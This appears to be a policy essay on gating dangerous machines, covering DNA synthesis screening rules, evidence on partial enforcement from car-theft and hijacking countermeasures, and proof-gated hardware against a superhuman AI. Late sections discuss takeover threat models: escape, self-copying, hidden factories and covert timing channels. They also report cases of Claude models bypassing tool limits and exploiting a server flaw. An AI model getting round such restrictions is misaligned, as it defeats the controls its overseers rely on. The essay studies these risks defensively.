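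The United States has moved slowly from advising nucleic acid synthesis screening toward requiring it. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s and the government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that made buying from compliant providers a condition of federal life sciences funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A new administration ordered a replacement in May 2025, due within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether one existed.

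The replacement policy came on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with NIST-tested software, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

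Benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order, now come under a rule that closely resembles a gate. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework asked manufacturers to build in the ability to screen sequences. The new policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. To turn this into a provable contract, designers would have to put the check in tamper-resistant hardware and require proof that the screener had applied the rule correctly, rather than relying on its assurance.

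The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. The policy also doesn't cover machines already sold. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them, and that the biologist Drew Endy doubts NIST will get enough money for its part. Companies have sold DNA synthesizers since the early 1980s, so several thousand older ones may still work. Most make only short strands, and turning those into a working virus takes considerable skill, so they are less dangerous than their number suggests.

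Other governments have similar gaps. Britain's guidance of October 2024 asks providers to screen but doesn't require it. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) counts as must-pass legislation. The proposal won't bind anyone unless the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also discusses New Zealand's efforts and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. That is plausible for large exporters but unlikely for a company that sells only at home.

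NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier and buyer. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes screening as a rare issue on which security, economic interests and industry expertise all support the same policy. Even with those advantages, the United States will have taken 17 years to move from voluntary guidance to a partial requirement. Grid controls and drones have more owners, and requirements for them would probably face more opponents.

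### When to add the next machines

For each kind of machine, a phased mandate could begin with a register of makers and large owners, then set a standard and have outsiders test the first gates by trying to defeat them. Once the gates withstood these tests, the law would ban sales of new ungated machines and set a date for retiring or retrofitting old ones, since waiting for them to wear out could take decades. American policy on DNA machines has reached the ban on new ungated ones, but only for federally funded buyers.

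Before moving on to another kind of machine, regulators should check whether the gates work and whether the danger justifies them. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 goals for DNA providers that could serve as tests of readiness. More than 80% of providers would screen both orders and customers, 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. If exactly 80% of providers screened, and 90% of those identified dangerous sequences, 72% of all providers would catch a dangerous order.

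That would stop most attackers who picked a provider at random, but not those who knew where to look. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which providers might let an order through. This secrecy is in tension with proof gates, whose rules are supposed to be open to inspection, but a regulator could publish the rule and keep each provider's test results confidential.

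Signs of danger have to trigger an extension early, because the extension itself takes time. If the ability of AI systems to misuse some kind of machine doubles every d months and gating that machine takes m months, the trigger should be set at

2^(−m/d)

of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of six months and three years of work, that is 1/64. At that point the AI would still look harmless in most tests, and a regulator would have trouble persuading anyone to spend money. Waiting for a disaster would be easier politically, but the gates would then arrive three years after it.

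The right trigger for requiring gates differs between machines. AI processors are already dangerous enough to justify gates, so the mandate should start as soon as on-chip gates survive outside attack. For grid controls, a reasonable trigger would be an AI that completes an attack on a realistic simulated utility in some small fraction of attempts. Drones might move up the list when one person with an AI can fly a hundred of them, or when investigators see attackers switching to them from gated machines. For vehicle fleets, size alone could be the trigger, with a gate required on any server that can command more than, say, 10,000 moving cars.

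Sometimes the danger will arrive before the gates are ready. Governments could then use buyer licenses, on-site inspectors and physical locks, which are cruder but already exist.

The schedule also has to last through changes of government. A new administration has replaced the 2024 American framework, and NTI points out that a future one can revise the new policy too. Congress could write the triggers into law, so that each extension takes effect once independent testers confirm that the conditions hold, unless legislators vote to stop it. The testers would have a great deal of power over an industry's costs. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks for DNA screening, so the companies that make the machines or sell the gates shouldn't choose the testers or pay them directly.

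## Whether partial enforcement still protects

A phased mandate leaves some routes open for years, and others perhaps for good. The weakest-link view holds that the easiest open route limits how well a regime protects, so gating a few kinds of machine achieves little until the rest are gated too. Another view is that gates help as soon as they make attacks more expensive, slower or more visible. The two views lead to very different assessments of the same gate, mostly because they assume different attackers.

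### The same gate under both views

Suppose n routes lead to a forbidden outcome and cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. An attacker who knows all of them pays

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

In a simple case, an attacker can buy a new DNA synthesizer for $10,000 or find and repair an old one for $12,000. A mandate then requires gates in new machines, and getting one without a gate now costs $1 million because somebody has to build it in secret. The attacker gets an old machine instead and pays only $2,000 more than before the mandate.

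The cost-raising view allows for attackers with less knowledge and less money. Attacker i knows only the routes in a set Kᵢ, has a budget of bᵢ, and can attack only if

min{cⱼ : j in Kᵢ} ≤ bᵢ.

Suppose 100 people want to carry out the attack. All of them can afford 10, 90 can afford 12 and five can afford 1,000. Everyone knows about new machines, but only one person in five, rich or poor, knows where to find an old one. Before the mandate, all 100 can act. Afterwards, 18 can buy an old machine. Four of the five richest don't know where to find one, but they can pay 1,000. The mandate has stopped 78 people, with the same costs as before.

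If finding an old machine takes months, and half of the people who know where to look give up, only about 14 remain.

The result depends heavily on how many people know about old machines. If four in five know, 73 people can still act. If everyone knows, 90 can, and the mandate stops only the ten who could afford 10 but not 12. As word spreads, the cost-raising view therefore turns into the weakest-link view, which applies from the start to an attacker who knows every route.

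### Weak links among the defenders

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a defense holds only if everybody does their part. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives the example of a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. The group then gets only as much protection as its least careful member provides.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this to computer systems. Suppose the probability of failure is e^(−x), where x is the smallest effort any owner makes. Each owner wants to stop once that probability falls to r, the owner's cost per unit of effort divided by the value of a working system. If nine owners have an r of 1% and the tenth has an r of 30%, the system fails 30% of the time. The other nine also do less than they would like, because any effort beyond the tenth owner's is wasted. When owners' costs differ, Varian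 finds that such systems become less reliable as more owners join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs.

In a gate regime, the tenth owner might be a state that certifies carelessly. According to Varian, making owners pay for failures isn't generally enough to fix this. A court has to set a standard of care and charge those who fall below it, and a gate mandate is such a standard. Hirshleifer is more hopeful because he finds that people neglect a shared good less when the smallest contribution determines the total than when contributions add up. But both models assume that every owner wants the defense to hold, which isn't true of an owner planning an attack.

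Varian also considers an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. If effort costs both sides the same and the outcome is worth 100 to the defender but only 10 to the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter them. If the values are reversed, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacker keeps attacking. The derivation is rough, because a curve that gives the defender diminishing returns gives the attacker increasing ones, so the attacker should attack with full force or not at all. But it supports the idea that a defense can succeed by making an attack not worth starting.

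Tegmark and Omohundro draw on both views. Their maxim about the weakest link concerns flaws in secure hardware, but it applies equally well to a regime with ungated machines. Elsewhere in the paper, they consider the effort and reward of an attack. They accept that an adversary who expends enough energy can probably destroy any device, and they suggest parts that disable themselves during a break-in to make physical attacks less rewarding. Goldhaber and Omohundro also reason about effort when they claim that each expansion of the safe zone makes a takeover harder.

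### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

Car theft provides the best natural experiment, because two countries introduced nearly the same steering lock but on different sets of cars. The lock holds the wheel in place once the driver removes the key, so a thief who starts the engine without the key still can't drive off.

West Germany's steering lock rule applied to new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and owners of existing ones had until the end of June 1962 to comply. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, reports that 20% fewer motor vehicles were stolen in 1963, the first full year of complete coverage, than in 1960. Thefts began rising again in the late 1960s and by 1980 were twice the 1960 level, mainly because of mopeds and motorcycles. But between 1969 and 1980 thefts rose by 92% and the number of vehicles by 91%, so the overall risk per vehicle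 hardly changed, and the risk for cars kept falling.

*Crime As Opportunity*, a 1976 British government study by Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, put the German fall in car theft at 62%. Webb explains that this figure is wrong because the police statistics included motorcycles in 1960 but not in 1963. There are no separate figures for cars before 1963, so nobody knows how much car theft fell at first.

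Some German thieves seem to have switched to mopeds. The rule exempted the slowest mopeds, and a thief can lift the front wheel of a locked moped and push it away. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of vehicle thefts. A helmet law then made them less convenient to steal, and moped theft fell sharply without thieves returning to cars. Webb thinks this supports the idea that protecting every car within a year broke young people's habit of stealing cars.

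In Britain, carmakers agreed to fit locks to new models from January 1970 and to all new cars from January 1971. Nobody had to fit them to older cars. Thieves took 42% more vehicles in 1973 than in 1969.

Mayhew and colleagues sampled recent thefts from each of London's 23 main police divisions in both years to see which cars thieves took. Cars up to three years old accounted for 20.9% of the thefts in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973, although their share of cars on the road had risen from 34% to 37%. An older car was therefore about twice as likely to be stolen as a new one in 1969, and about 11 times as likely in 1973. No comparable requirement covered commercial vehicles and motorcycles. Among thefts of those, the share involving new ones rose from 19% to 22.5%, so thieves hadn't lost interest in new vehicles in general.

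The risk to an older car nearly doubled over the same four years. Displacement can explain only part of this, because new cars had made up only about a fifth of thefts. Even if every thief who would have stolen a new car stole an older one instead, thefts of older cars would have risen by about a quarter. The rest must have come from a general rise in car theft, which the locks did too little to offset.

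The comparison between the countries is imperfect because Germany tested its locks centrally, while London police officers said in 1971 that they could defeat many of the British ones. British results improved somewhat as more cars had locks. Between 1980 and 1990, thefts of vehicles rose by about 21% per registered vehicle, while thefts from vehicles more than doubled. American carmakers also fitted locks only to new cars, but the US theft rate fell until 1983, which Webb attributes partly to Americans replacing their cars faster.

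### Engine immobilizers

An engine immobilizer blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition, so thieves can't hot-wire the car. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) measured the effect using records of all Dutch car thefts from 1995 to 2008.

The researchers followed 24 car models, such as the Volkswagen Golf, that manufacturers sold both before and after the immobilizer became standard, which happened between 1995 and 1998 depending on the model. Whether a car had the device depended on its model and build date, not on how worried its owner was about theft. The researchers compared theft rates for cars built before and after the change, adjusting for the car's age, its year of manufacture and the year of the theft. To measure displacement, they checked whether thieves took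 unprotected cars more often once protected ones were on the road.

In the working paper's estimates, the theft rate fell 51% for cars with the device and rose 30% for older cars without it, for a net fall of 37%. The paper describes these changes as 72%, 26% and 46%, but those figures are changes in the logarithm of the theft rate, not ordinary percentages. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a 40% reduction after displacement.

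It also estimates that 34 cars need the device to prevent one theft. Thieves took about 0.5% of Dutch cars a year before the change, and a car lasted about 14.5 years, so a 40% reduction prevents

0.005 × 14.5 × 0.4 = 0.029

thefts per car, or one for every 34 cars. At 50 euros each, that is 1,700 euros per theft. The social cost of a car theft is several times higher, with estimates from about 5,000 to 12,000 euros.

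The benefit depends a lot on coverage. If theft falls by 37% for cars with the device and rises by 30% for the others, total theft falls by less than 4% when half the cars have it, and by 30% when nine in ten do. These figures are rough because the displacement estimate is imprecise and the amount of displacement must change with coverage. But theft in several countries followed a similar pattern. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a British government report, compared thefts in the five years before and after about half of each country's vehicles had immobilizers.

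| Country | Half of vehicles covered | Change in thefts, five years before | Change in thefts, five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Vehicle theft fell later in North America, where immobilizers spread more slowly. This is good evidence that immobilizers caused much of the fall, but they didn't cause all of it. Vehicle theft in England and Wales began to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had an immobilizer, and burglary fell at about the same time. Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilizers with between a quarter and half of the total fall in vehicle theft there.

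An earlier British study, Brown and Thomas's *Aging Vehicles* (2003), compared theft rates by the age of the car. It found that some thefts shifted to older and newer vehicles, but the overall reduction was larger. In Australia, total thefts kept rising until 2001 because thieves could still find plenty of older cars.

Western Australia went further than the rest of the country. It began subsidizing immobilizers for existing cars in 1997, but few owners took up the offer. From 1999, anyone who bought a used car less than 25 years old had to make sure it had an immobilizer. Thefts in the state had fallen 64% from their peak by 2009, while thefts nationally took until 2013 to fall 62%. Thefts in the state may already have been falling before the scheme, so the policy may not have started the decline. But by 2008 the most stolen age group there was cars less than five years old, whereas nationally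 it was cars aged 15 to 19. This suggests that thieves in the state were running short of old cars that were easy to steal.

The working paper's estimates imply that theft fell by about half in the cheapest classes of car. For executive cars it fell by about 15%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Casual thieves tend to take cheap cars, while professionals go for expensive ones. Morgan and colleagues report that some of the remaining thieves turned to burglary and robbery to get the keys, which is worse for the victim than having a car stolen from the street. After about ten years, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key.

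### Hidden trackers and airport metal detectors

Partial coverage can work unusually well if attackers can't tell which targets are protected. LoJack is a hidden radio tracker that helps police find stolen cars. Morgan and colleagues describe research by Ayres and Levitt, who found that it reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of vehicles typically had it after five years. If 2% of cars have trackers, a professional thief who steals 100 cars a year has an 87% chance of taking at least one that has a tracker. Morgan and colleagues are more cautious about the size of the effect, because in four of the ten states they examined, theft had already peaked before LoJack arrived.

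When LoJack was introduced in one car model in a Mexican state with a lot of publicity, thefts of that model fell there but rose in neighboring states, where the same model had no tracker. This supports keeping DNA providers' test results confidential. But someone who needs only one machine and picks it at random has just a 2% chance of choosing one with a tracker.

Airport metal detectors provide evidence about more determined attackers. The United States began screening every airline passenger in January 1973, and hijackings of American planes fell from more than two dozen in 1972 to a few a year. Many of the earlier hijackers wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and most people with those aims seem to have given up on hijacking.

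Terrorists adapted more. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler modeled quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, allowing each kind of attack to affect the others. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased, as did assassinations. Strengthening embassy buildings similarly led to fewer sieges and more assassinations.

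Whether the public gained depends on how much harm the substitute attacks did. An assassination usually kills fewer people than a hijacking puts at risk, though most hijacking victims survived. On September 11, 2001, after screening had looked like a success for almost three decades, hijackers used four planes to kill nearly 3,000 people. The rules then allowed passengers to carry small knives, so the attack exploited a bad rule rather than a way around screening. Even so, it shows that a long run of prevented small attacks is weak evidence about the chance of a very large one.

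### When one success is catastrophic

Immobilizers helped because most car thieves were casual and the alternatives to hot-wiring were harder. Breaking into a house for the keys, for example, takes more nerve. A third of a million thefts is also much better than half a million. Manufacturers could learn from the thefts that still happened, and in 1992 the British government began publishing theft rates by model to encourage them to improve the models with the worst rates.

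An engineered pandemic is different in most of these ways. In the earlier example, the mandate stopped 78 of 100 people, but all five of the richest could still act. Suppose each of those five has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, and each of the other 95 has a 0.1% chance because they lack the skill. The mandate then lowers the expected number of pandemics from 0.595 to 0.517, a reduction of only 13%. Counting how many attackers a gate deters can therefore greatly exaggerate its value.

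The quality of substitutes varies more. An old synthesizer may be nearly as good as a new one, but nuclear weapons have almost no substitute, so even a single good gate on them could matter.

Learning from failures is hardest of all. Regulators can study a thousand car thefts to work out which lock thieves are beating, but those trying to prevent pandemics may see no attacks for years, which could mean that the gates work or that nobody has tried. Near misses and realistic tests provide some evidence, but near misses mostly involve attackers who were noticed, and tests mostly involve people hired to play attackers.

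Partial enforcement can still help against catastrophes despite these differences. If there is a 1% chance of a successful attack each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 39%. Cutting the yearly risk by 40%, to 0.6%, lowers the 50-year figure to 26%. For a pandemic that might kill millions, that reduction would be well worth a moderate expense. It would also allow more time to develop better vaccines or widen the gating. But the harm would still be far from impossible, and a government that believed it was impossible might neglect its other defenses.

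### Adding layers

Some of those other defenses work whichever machine the attacker uses. Suppose governments restrict a chemical that old and new synthesizers both need, and this adds 50 to the cost of either route. The cost of the cheapest attack then rises from 12 to 62, whereas the gate on new machines added only 2. Vaccines and disease surveillance also help regardless of where the virus came from. A defense that covers every route can therefore protect more than a much stronger one that covers only one.

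Planners often estimate the strength of several layers by multiplying their failure rates. If an attacker has to get past three layers and each fails 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that getting past one layer makes getting past the next no more likely.

Layers that share a chip design or a supplier break this assumption, since one flaw can defeat them all. But it can fail even when the layers have nothing in common, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose 90% of attackers are amateurs who have a 1% chance of beating any given layer, and 10% are experts who have a 91% chance. Each layer, tested alone, would fail 10% of the time, so multiplying the rates for three layers gives an overall failure rate of 0.1%. But anyone who has beaten the first layer is probably an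 expert, and so is likely to beat the others too. Experts get past all three layers about 75% of the time, which makes the actual overall failure rate about 7.5%, or 75 times the multiplied rate.

Layers of different kinds reduce this problem, because few people are equally good at hacking a gate, forging a certificate and growing a virus. But a capable AI might provide all three skills, and adding more kinds of layer would then help less.

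Multiplying the layers' failure rates also assumes that the attacker gets only one try. If each of three layers fails one time in ten, an attacker who has to start over after every mistake needs 1,000 attempts on average, while one who can keep trying each layer until it fails needs about 30.

Detection can restore much of the protection. If each failed try has a 20% chance of leading to an arrest, the attacker has about a 36% chance of getting past one layer before being caught, and less than a 5% chance of getting past all three. A gated synthesizer could report every request it refuses, which would help investigators notice someone trying to get past the controls, but an old synthesizer in a private workshop sends no reports, so its owner can fail any number of times without anyone knowing.

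## Enforcement against a superhuman adversary

Most car thieves and hijackers had limited skill, patience and knowledge, and many gave up when their usual method stopped working. Proponents of proof gates are preparing for an adversary without those limits. Tegmark said in the 2023 talk that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent opponent, because designers have to make it impossible for it to win. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is probably the only way to do that.

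### The argument from completeness

The argument for proof-gated hardware starts from the premise that no intelligence can prove a false statement or break the laws of physics. A gate that depends only on those limits should therefore hold against any adversary, provided its designers have described it correctly.

The next step uses Gödel's completeness theorem, proved in 1929. A model of a set of axioms is a structure in which every axiom is true. By the theorem, any statement that is true in every model of the axioms can be proved from them. So if a safety property has no proof, at least one situation fits all the axioms about the device and is still unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. They conclude that there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and that only infrastructure with a proof is safe from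 an AI able to find that way.

For a finite machine, the same conclusion follows without Gödel. Suppose a valve controller has eight possible states, one of them dangerous. An engineer lists every state the controller can reach from its initial state under any sequence of inputs. If the dangerous state isn't on the list, the list is a proof of safety. Otherwise, an attacker can reach that state in at most seven steps.

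Real machines have too many states for such lists. A controller with 64 kilobytes of memory has 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ possible states, a number with more than 157,000 digits. Either a proof or an attack must exist, but both sides might search forever without finding either. The proponents recommend keeping the machine simple, which makes proofs easier to find.

The argument also makes no distinction between likely and unlikely violations. A burglar could guess the key to any electronic lock, so nobody can prove that the lock will keep every burglar out. But if the key has 128 random bits, a blind guess has almost no chance of success, however intelligent the burglar is. Designers need a proof that the chance of failure is below some limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro list such proofs among their research problems. Their conclusion is therefore a little too strong as logic, but it is sensible engineering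 advice because complex systems that nobody has proved safe usually have flaws.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof about a gated synthesizer covers only that synthesizer, under the conditions that the axioms describe. Omohundro accepts this in the discussion below his post with Goldhaber, where he writes that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. He gives the example that engineers have good models of how a steel beam bends, but those models fail if an adversary has tampered with the steel at the mill.

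For the most secure devices, Omohundro wants proofs that hold against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. He argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, so the foundations for such proofs exist. A critic replied that nobody has even derived how water freezes from that theory, and that engineers use different approximations for each kind of problem. A superhuman adversary would look for conditions in which one of those approximations fails.

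Ungated machines and people are a bigger gap, because the axioms leave them out. If the designers added them and then tried to prove that nobody will start an engineered pandemic, they would fail, because an ungated synthesizer provides a way to start one. By Tegmark and Omohundro's own reasoning, a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way. The completeness argument therefore supports the objection when applied to the whole world instead of one device, because it implies that a partly gated world is unsafe against such an AI even if every gate is perfect.

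Ungated machines also make proofs about gated ones less useful. One participant in an online debate about formal verification asked how anyone could prove that a program will never send a series of innocent-looking messages that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server. The proof would need an exact description of every such server on the internet. Replacing the old software with proven software, Omohundro's usual answer, would help only once everyone had installed it.

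### What changes with ability

A superhuman adversary would probably know the easiest way around the hardware, which a human attacker may not, so the regime would be about as strong as its defense against that route.

Current models already look for ways around restrictions, at least occasionally. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee, or used an outside web service to avoid a limit on one of their tools. These cases resemble a bypass. It also describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which is closer to a breach.

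These cases support the premise that a capable system will look for ungated means, and suggest it may do so even when nobody has asked it to attack anything. They are weak evidence about a hostile superhuman AI, because the restrictions were ordinary software limits and Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. That barrier is much simpler than a list of forbidden actions, but it can't be used for a product that needs the web.

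A more capable adversary could also combine devices that are harmless on their own. Regulators might review 1,000 kinds of device one at a time, but those devices form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. If only one in a million of those groups of three were dangerous, there would be about 166 dangerous groups. Defenders could use AI to search for them too, but they would have to find and block nearly all of them, while the adversary needs only one.

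Persuasion is harder to predict. Today's models can get more people to sign a petition, and nobody knows how much more people would do for a more skilled persuader. Some people may refuse to help with a massacre whatever anyone tells them, but a better deceiver could hide what they were helping with.

Software can also hide in ways that people can't, because it can copy itself. If investigators have an independent 99% chance of finding each copy, their chance of finding all 1,000 copies is about 1 in 23,000. The copies may not need much hardware either. Omohundro, in a reply to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, worries that tiny models running on phones may become powerful enough to cause harm.

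Greater ability helps with some obstacles much more than others. A brilliant planner can work out in seconds where to find an old synthesizer, but still has to get the machine, and the virus won't grow any faster. Gates on things that are physically scarce, such as nuclear weapons, should therefore stay useful longer than gates that mainly raise the knowledge or skill required. This wouldn't hold for an adversary that could make the scarce things itself.

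### A factory in the desert

In 2024 a critic argued to Omohundro online that an AI trying to take over could act outside all human infrastructure, so protecting that infrastructure would be a partial solution at best. The critic said the AI could hide underground or off the planet and use self-replicating machines to build whatever it needed, though the AI would need decent robots to get started.

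Omohundro called the problem of hidden AIs "potentially huge". He wrote that his designs for a peaceful and abundant end state require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the risk to be highest before that state is reached. To find hidden AIs, he suggested networks of sensors that provably report nothing unless they detect a specified situation. Countries that distrust one another might accept such sensors. He admitted that he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well.

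The threat from the hidden factory depends on how much it can make for itself. If a workshop could copy itself every six months, one would become 1,024 in five years. Small groups today can make only very simple chips, so for a long time the workshops would probably have to buy theirs. At 500 microcontrollers per workshop, they would need about half a million in total, which nobody would notice in a market of tens of billions a year. Advanced AI chips would be much harder to buy unnoticed in large numbers, so a hidden factory might build drones long before it could support a frontier data center. An off-planet factory looks much less plausible for now, since it would have to begin with a rocket launch that several governments would see.

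A single proven infrastructure would leave no ungated machines to use. In his discussion with Goldhaber, Omohundro describes possible end states with absolute limits on the world's total computing power and on uncontrolled self-improvement. But the objection is that nobody can gate every machine, so describing an end state in which every machine is gated doesn't refute it. Omohundro writes in the same discussion that "everything depends on how we get from the present state to that future state".

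The sensor network is the only part of the reply that deals with machines outside the regime. Each sensor would contain secure hardware running a program that analyzes the readings on the spot. A proof would show that the program sends an alarm if the readings match an agreed pattern and otherwise sends nothing. A country that trusted the proof and the hardware could then allow foreign sensors on its territory without revealing its military secrets.

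The number of sensors is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Placing one in every square kilometer of land would take about 149 million sensors, less than 1% of the number of connected devices in the world. If each sensor took a reading every hour, a false alarm rate of one in a billion readings would produce about 1,300 false alarms a year, which inspectors could handle. A rate of one in a million would produce about 1.3 million false alarms a year.

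Defining the pattern is much harder. A proof can guarantee that the sensor reports only what matches the pattern, but not that a hidden AI will match it. A small data center draws about as much power as a hotel, and an ungated workshop may look and sound like a legal one. A program that could recognize unfamiliar disguises would be large and complicated, which makes it harder to prove secure. The adversary might also shield the factory or feed a sensor false readings. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems and suggest checking several sensors against one another.

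Somebody has to act on an alarm. If the factory is in a country that refuses inspection, its neighbors could have a perfect detector and still be unable to stop it. The sensors also have to be in place before the AI is hidden and well supplied, so they would be too late if installing them took as long as most of the hardware programs described earlier.

Omohundro's judgment about the transition is therefore the most important part of the exchange. The guarantee would be weaker while people were still joining than after everyone had joined, so an adversary that understood this would have a reason to act early.

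### Guarantees for a limited range of ability

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes guarantees only for AIs within a band of abilities, not for every possible intelligence. The band runs from systems that could significantly help rogue actors cause large-scale harm up to, but not including, systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An AI inside the band might manipulate the people it talks to, copy itself to other computers, or do the research to improve itself. The post proposes keeping such an AI in a secure container and using only outputs that pass a verifier.

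The upper limit makes the claim more believable, because a proof of physical safety assumes some model of physics, and an AI that discovered new physics could do things that model doesn't cover. The post also describes the approach as less suited to problems that depend on what individual humans do.

One of its ideas would limit how much a contained AI could influence the people outside by requiring it to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. After 1,000 questions it could have sent 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. Most engineering problems have many good solutions, so the post's alternative is to cap the information in the AI's choice. Choosing among 1,024 acceptable bridge designs conveys up to 10 bits.

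Commenters found gaps in this. One pointed out that the AI could send extra information through how long it takes to answer. Another asked how anyone could build a formal model of human psychology that never underestimates how easily people can be manipulated. The best suggestion was to assume that people are safe from manipulation if the AI sends them fewer than some number of bits, but nobody knows the number.

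Hatfield-Dodds, who had called formal verification overrated, complained in a reply that the case for it keeps shifting: advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about near-future AI in general when arguing that they are important. He conceded that these are often different advocates. The criticism is fair, and the band doesn't remove it, because an AI well within the band could still run on ungated computers. The post itself lists escape and self-copying among the dangers, and a container has no effect on a copy that is already outside it.

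According to the post, verified software and better-protected infrastructure would give that copy less to attack. This again treats safeguards as a way to make attacks harder. One supporter compared the approach to adding slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, and said that if others agreed, "guaranteed safe" would be a misnomer.

### How much time a gate buys

If gates only delay a superhuman adversary, their value depends on the length of the delay. Suppose the adversary's relevant ability doubles every d months, and a gate makes the attack k times harder. The gate then buys

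d × log₂ k

months. Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggest a possible value for d. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubling every four months. METR measures length by how long people take. With d = 4, making an attack ten times harder buys 4 × 3.32, or about 13 months.

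| How much harder the attack becomes | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 100 times | 13 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 1,000 times | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months |

Each further year at the middle rate requires another eightfold increase in difficulty. The American switch to digital television took about 40 months once the date was firm. Gates would have to make the attack about 1,000 times harder to hold for that long, and about 33,000 times harder to hold for five years.

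The comparison is loose for several reasons. A task that takes a person ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard, and many attacks depend more on money, materials or access than on length. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, whereas someone using an old synthesizer also has to wait for biological processes. Some obstacles can't be expressed as a finite multiplier. If the cheapest ungated route stays open at the same price, the gate doesn't delay an attacker at all.

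AI is also improving unevenly, and Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker where success is hard to check. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Breaking into a computer gives quick feedback, so AI's hacking ability may grow at something like METR's rate. Keeping a factory hidden for years gives almost no feedback until the plan fails, so AI could be slower to improve at it.

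### What to do with the time

Omohundro takes a similar view of delay when he discusses pausing AI. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but thinks a pause would give people only a short extension, which they must use to build provable safety. A skeptic in the same discussion estimated that the whole program would take a Manhattan Project of five to ten years, even with help from powerful AI. Omohundro answered that AIs will do most of the work if they improve as fast as forecasters predict. The skeptic accepted that, but was more worried about changing people's habits and upgrading physical infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that the human response is "the great unknown".

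The skeptic has the stronger point about hardware. Defenders' AI improves too, so they can probably keep up in designing gates and finding proofs, but technicians still have to install the hardware. In the earlier example of a million industrial controllers, one extra year would let 3,000 technicians fit gateways to about two-thirds of the controllers, or replace about one-sixth. A year would help much more if the designs, rules and contracts with manufacturers were ready at the start.

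Some of the year should also go to defenses that work whichever route an adversary takes, such as vaccines, because better gates on new machines would not restrict the old ones.

### How soon such an adversary might exist

Forecasters disagree sharply about when AI will become superhuman. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human research team in the world without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at 50%.

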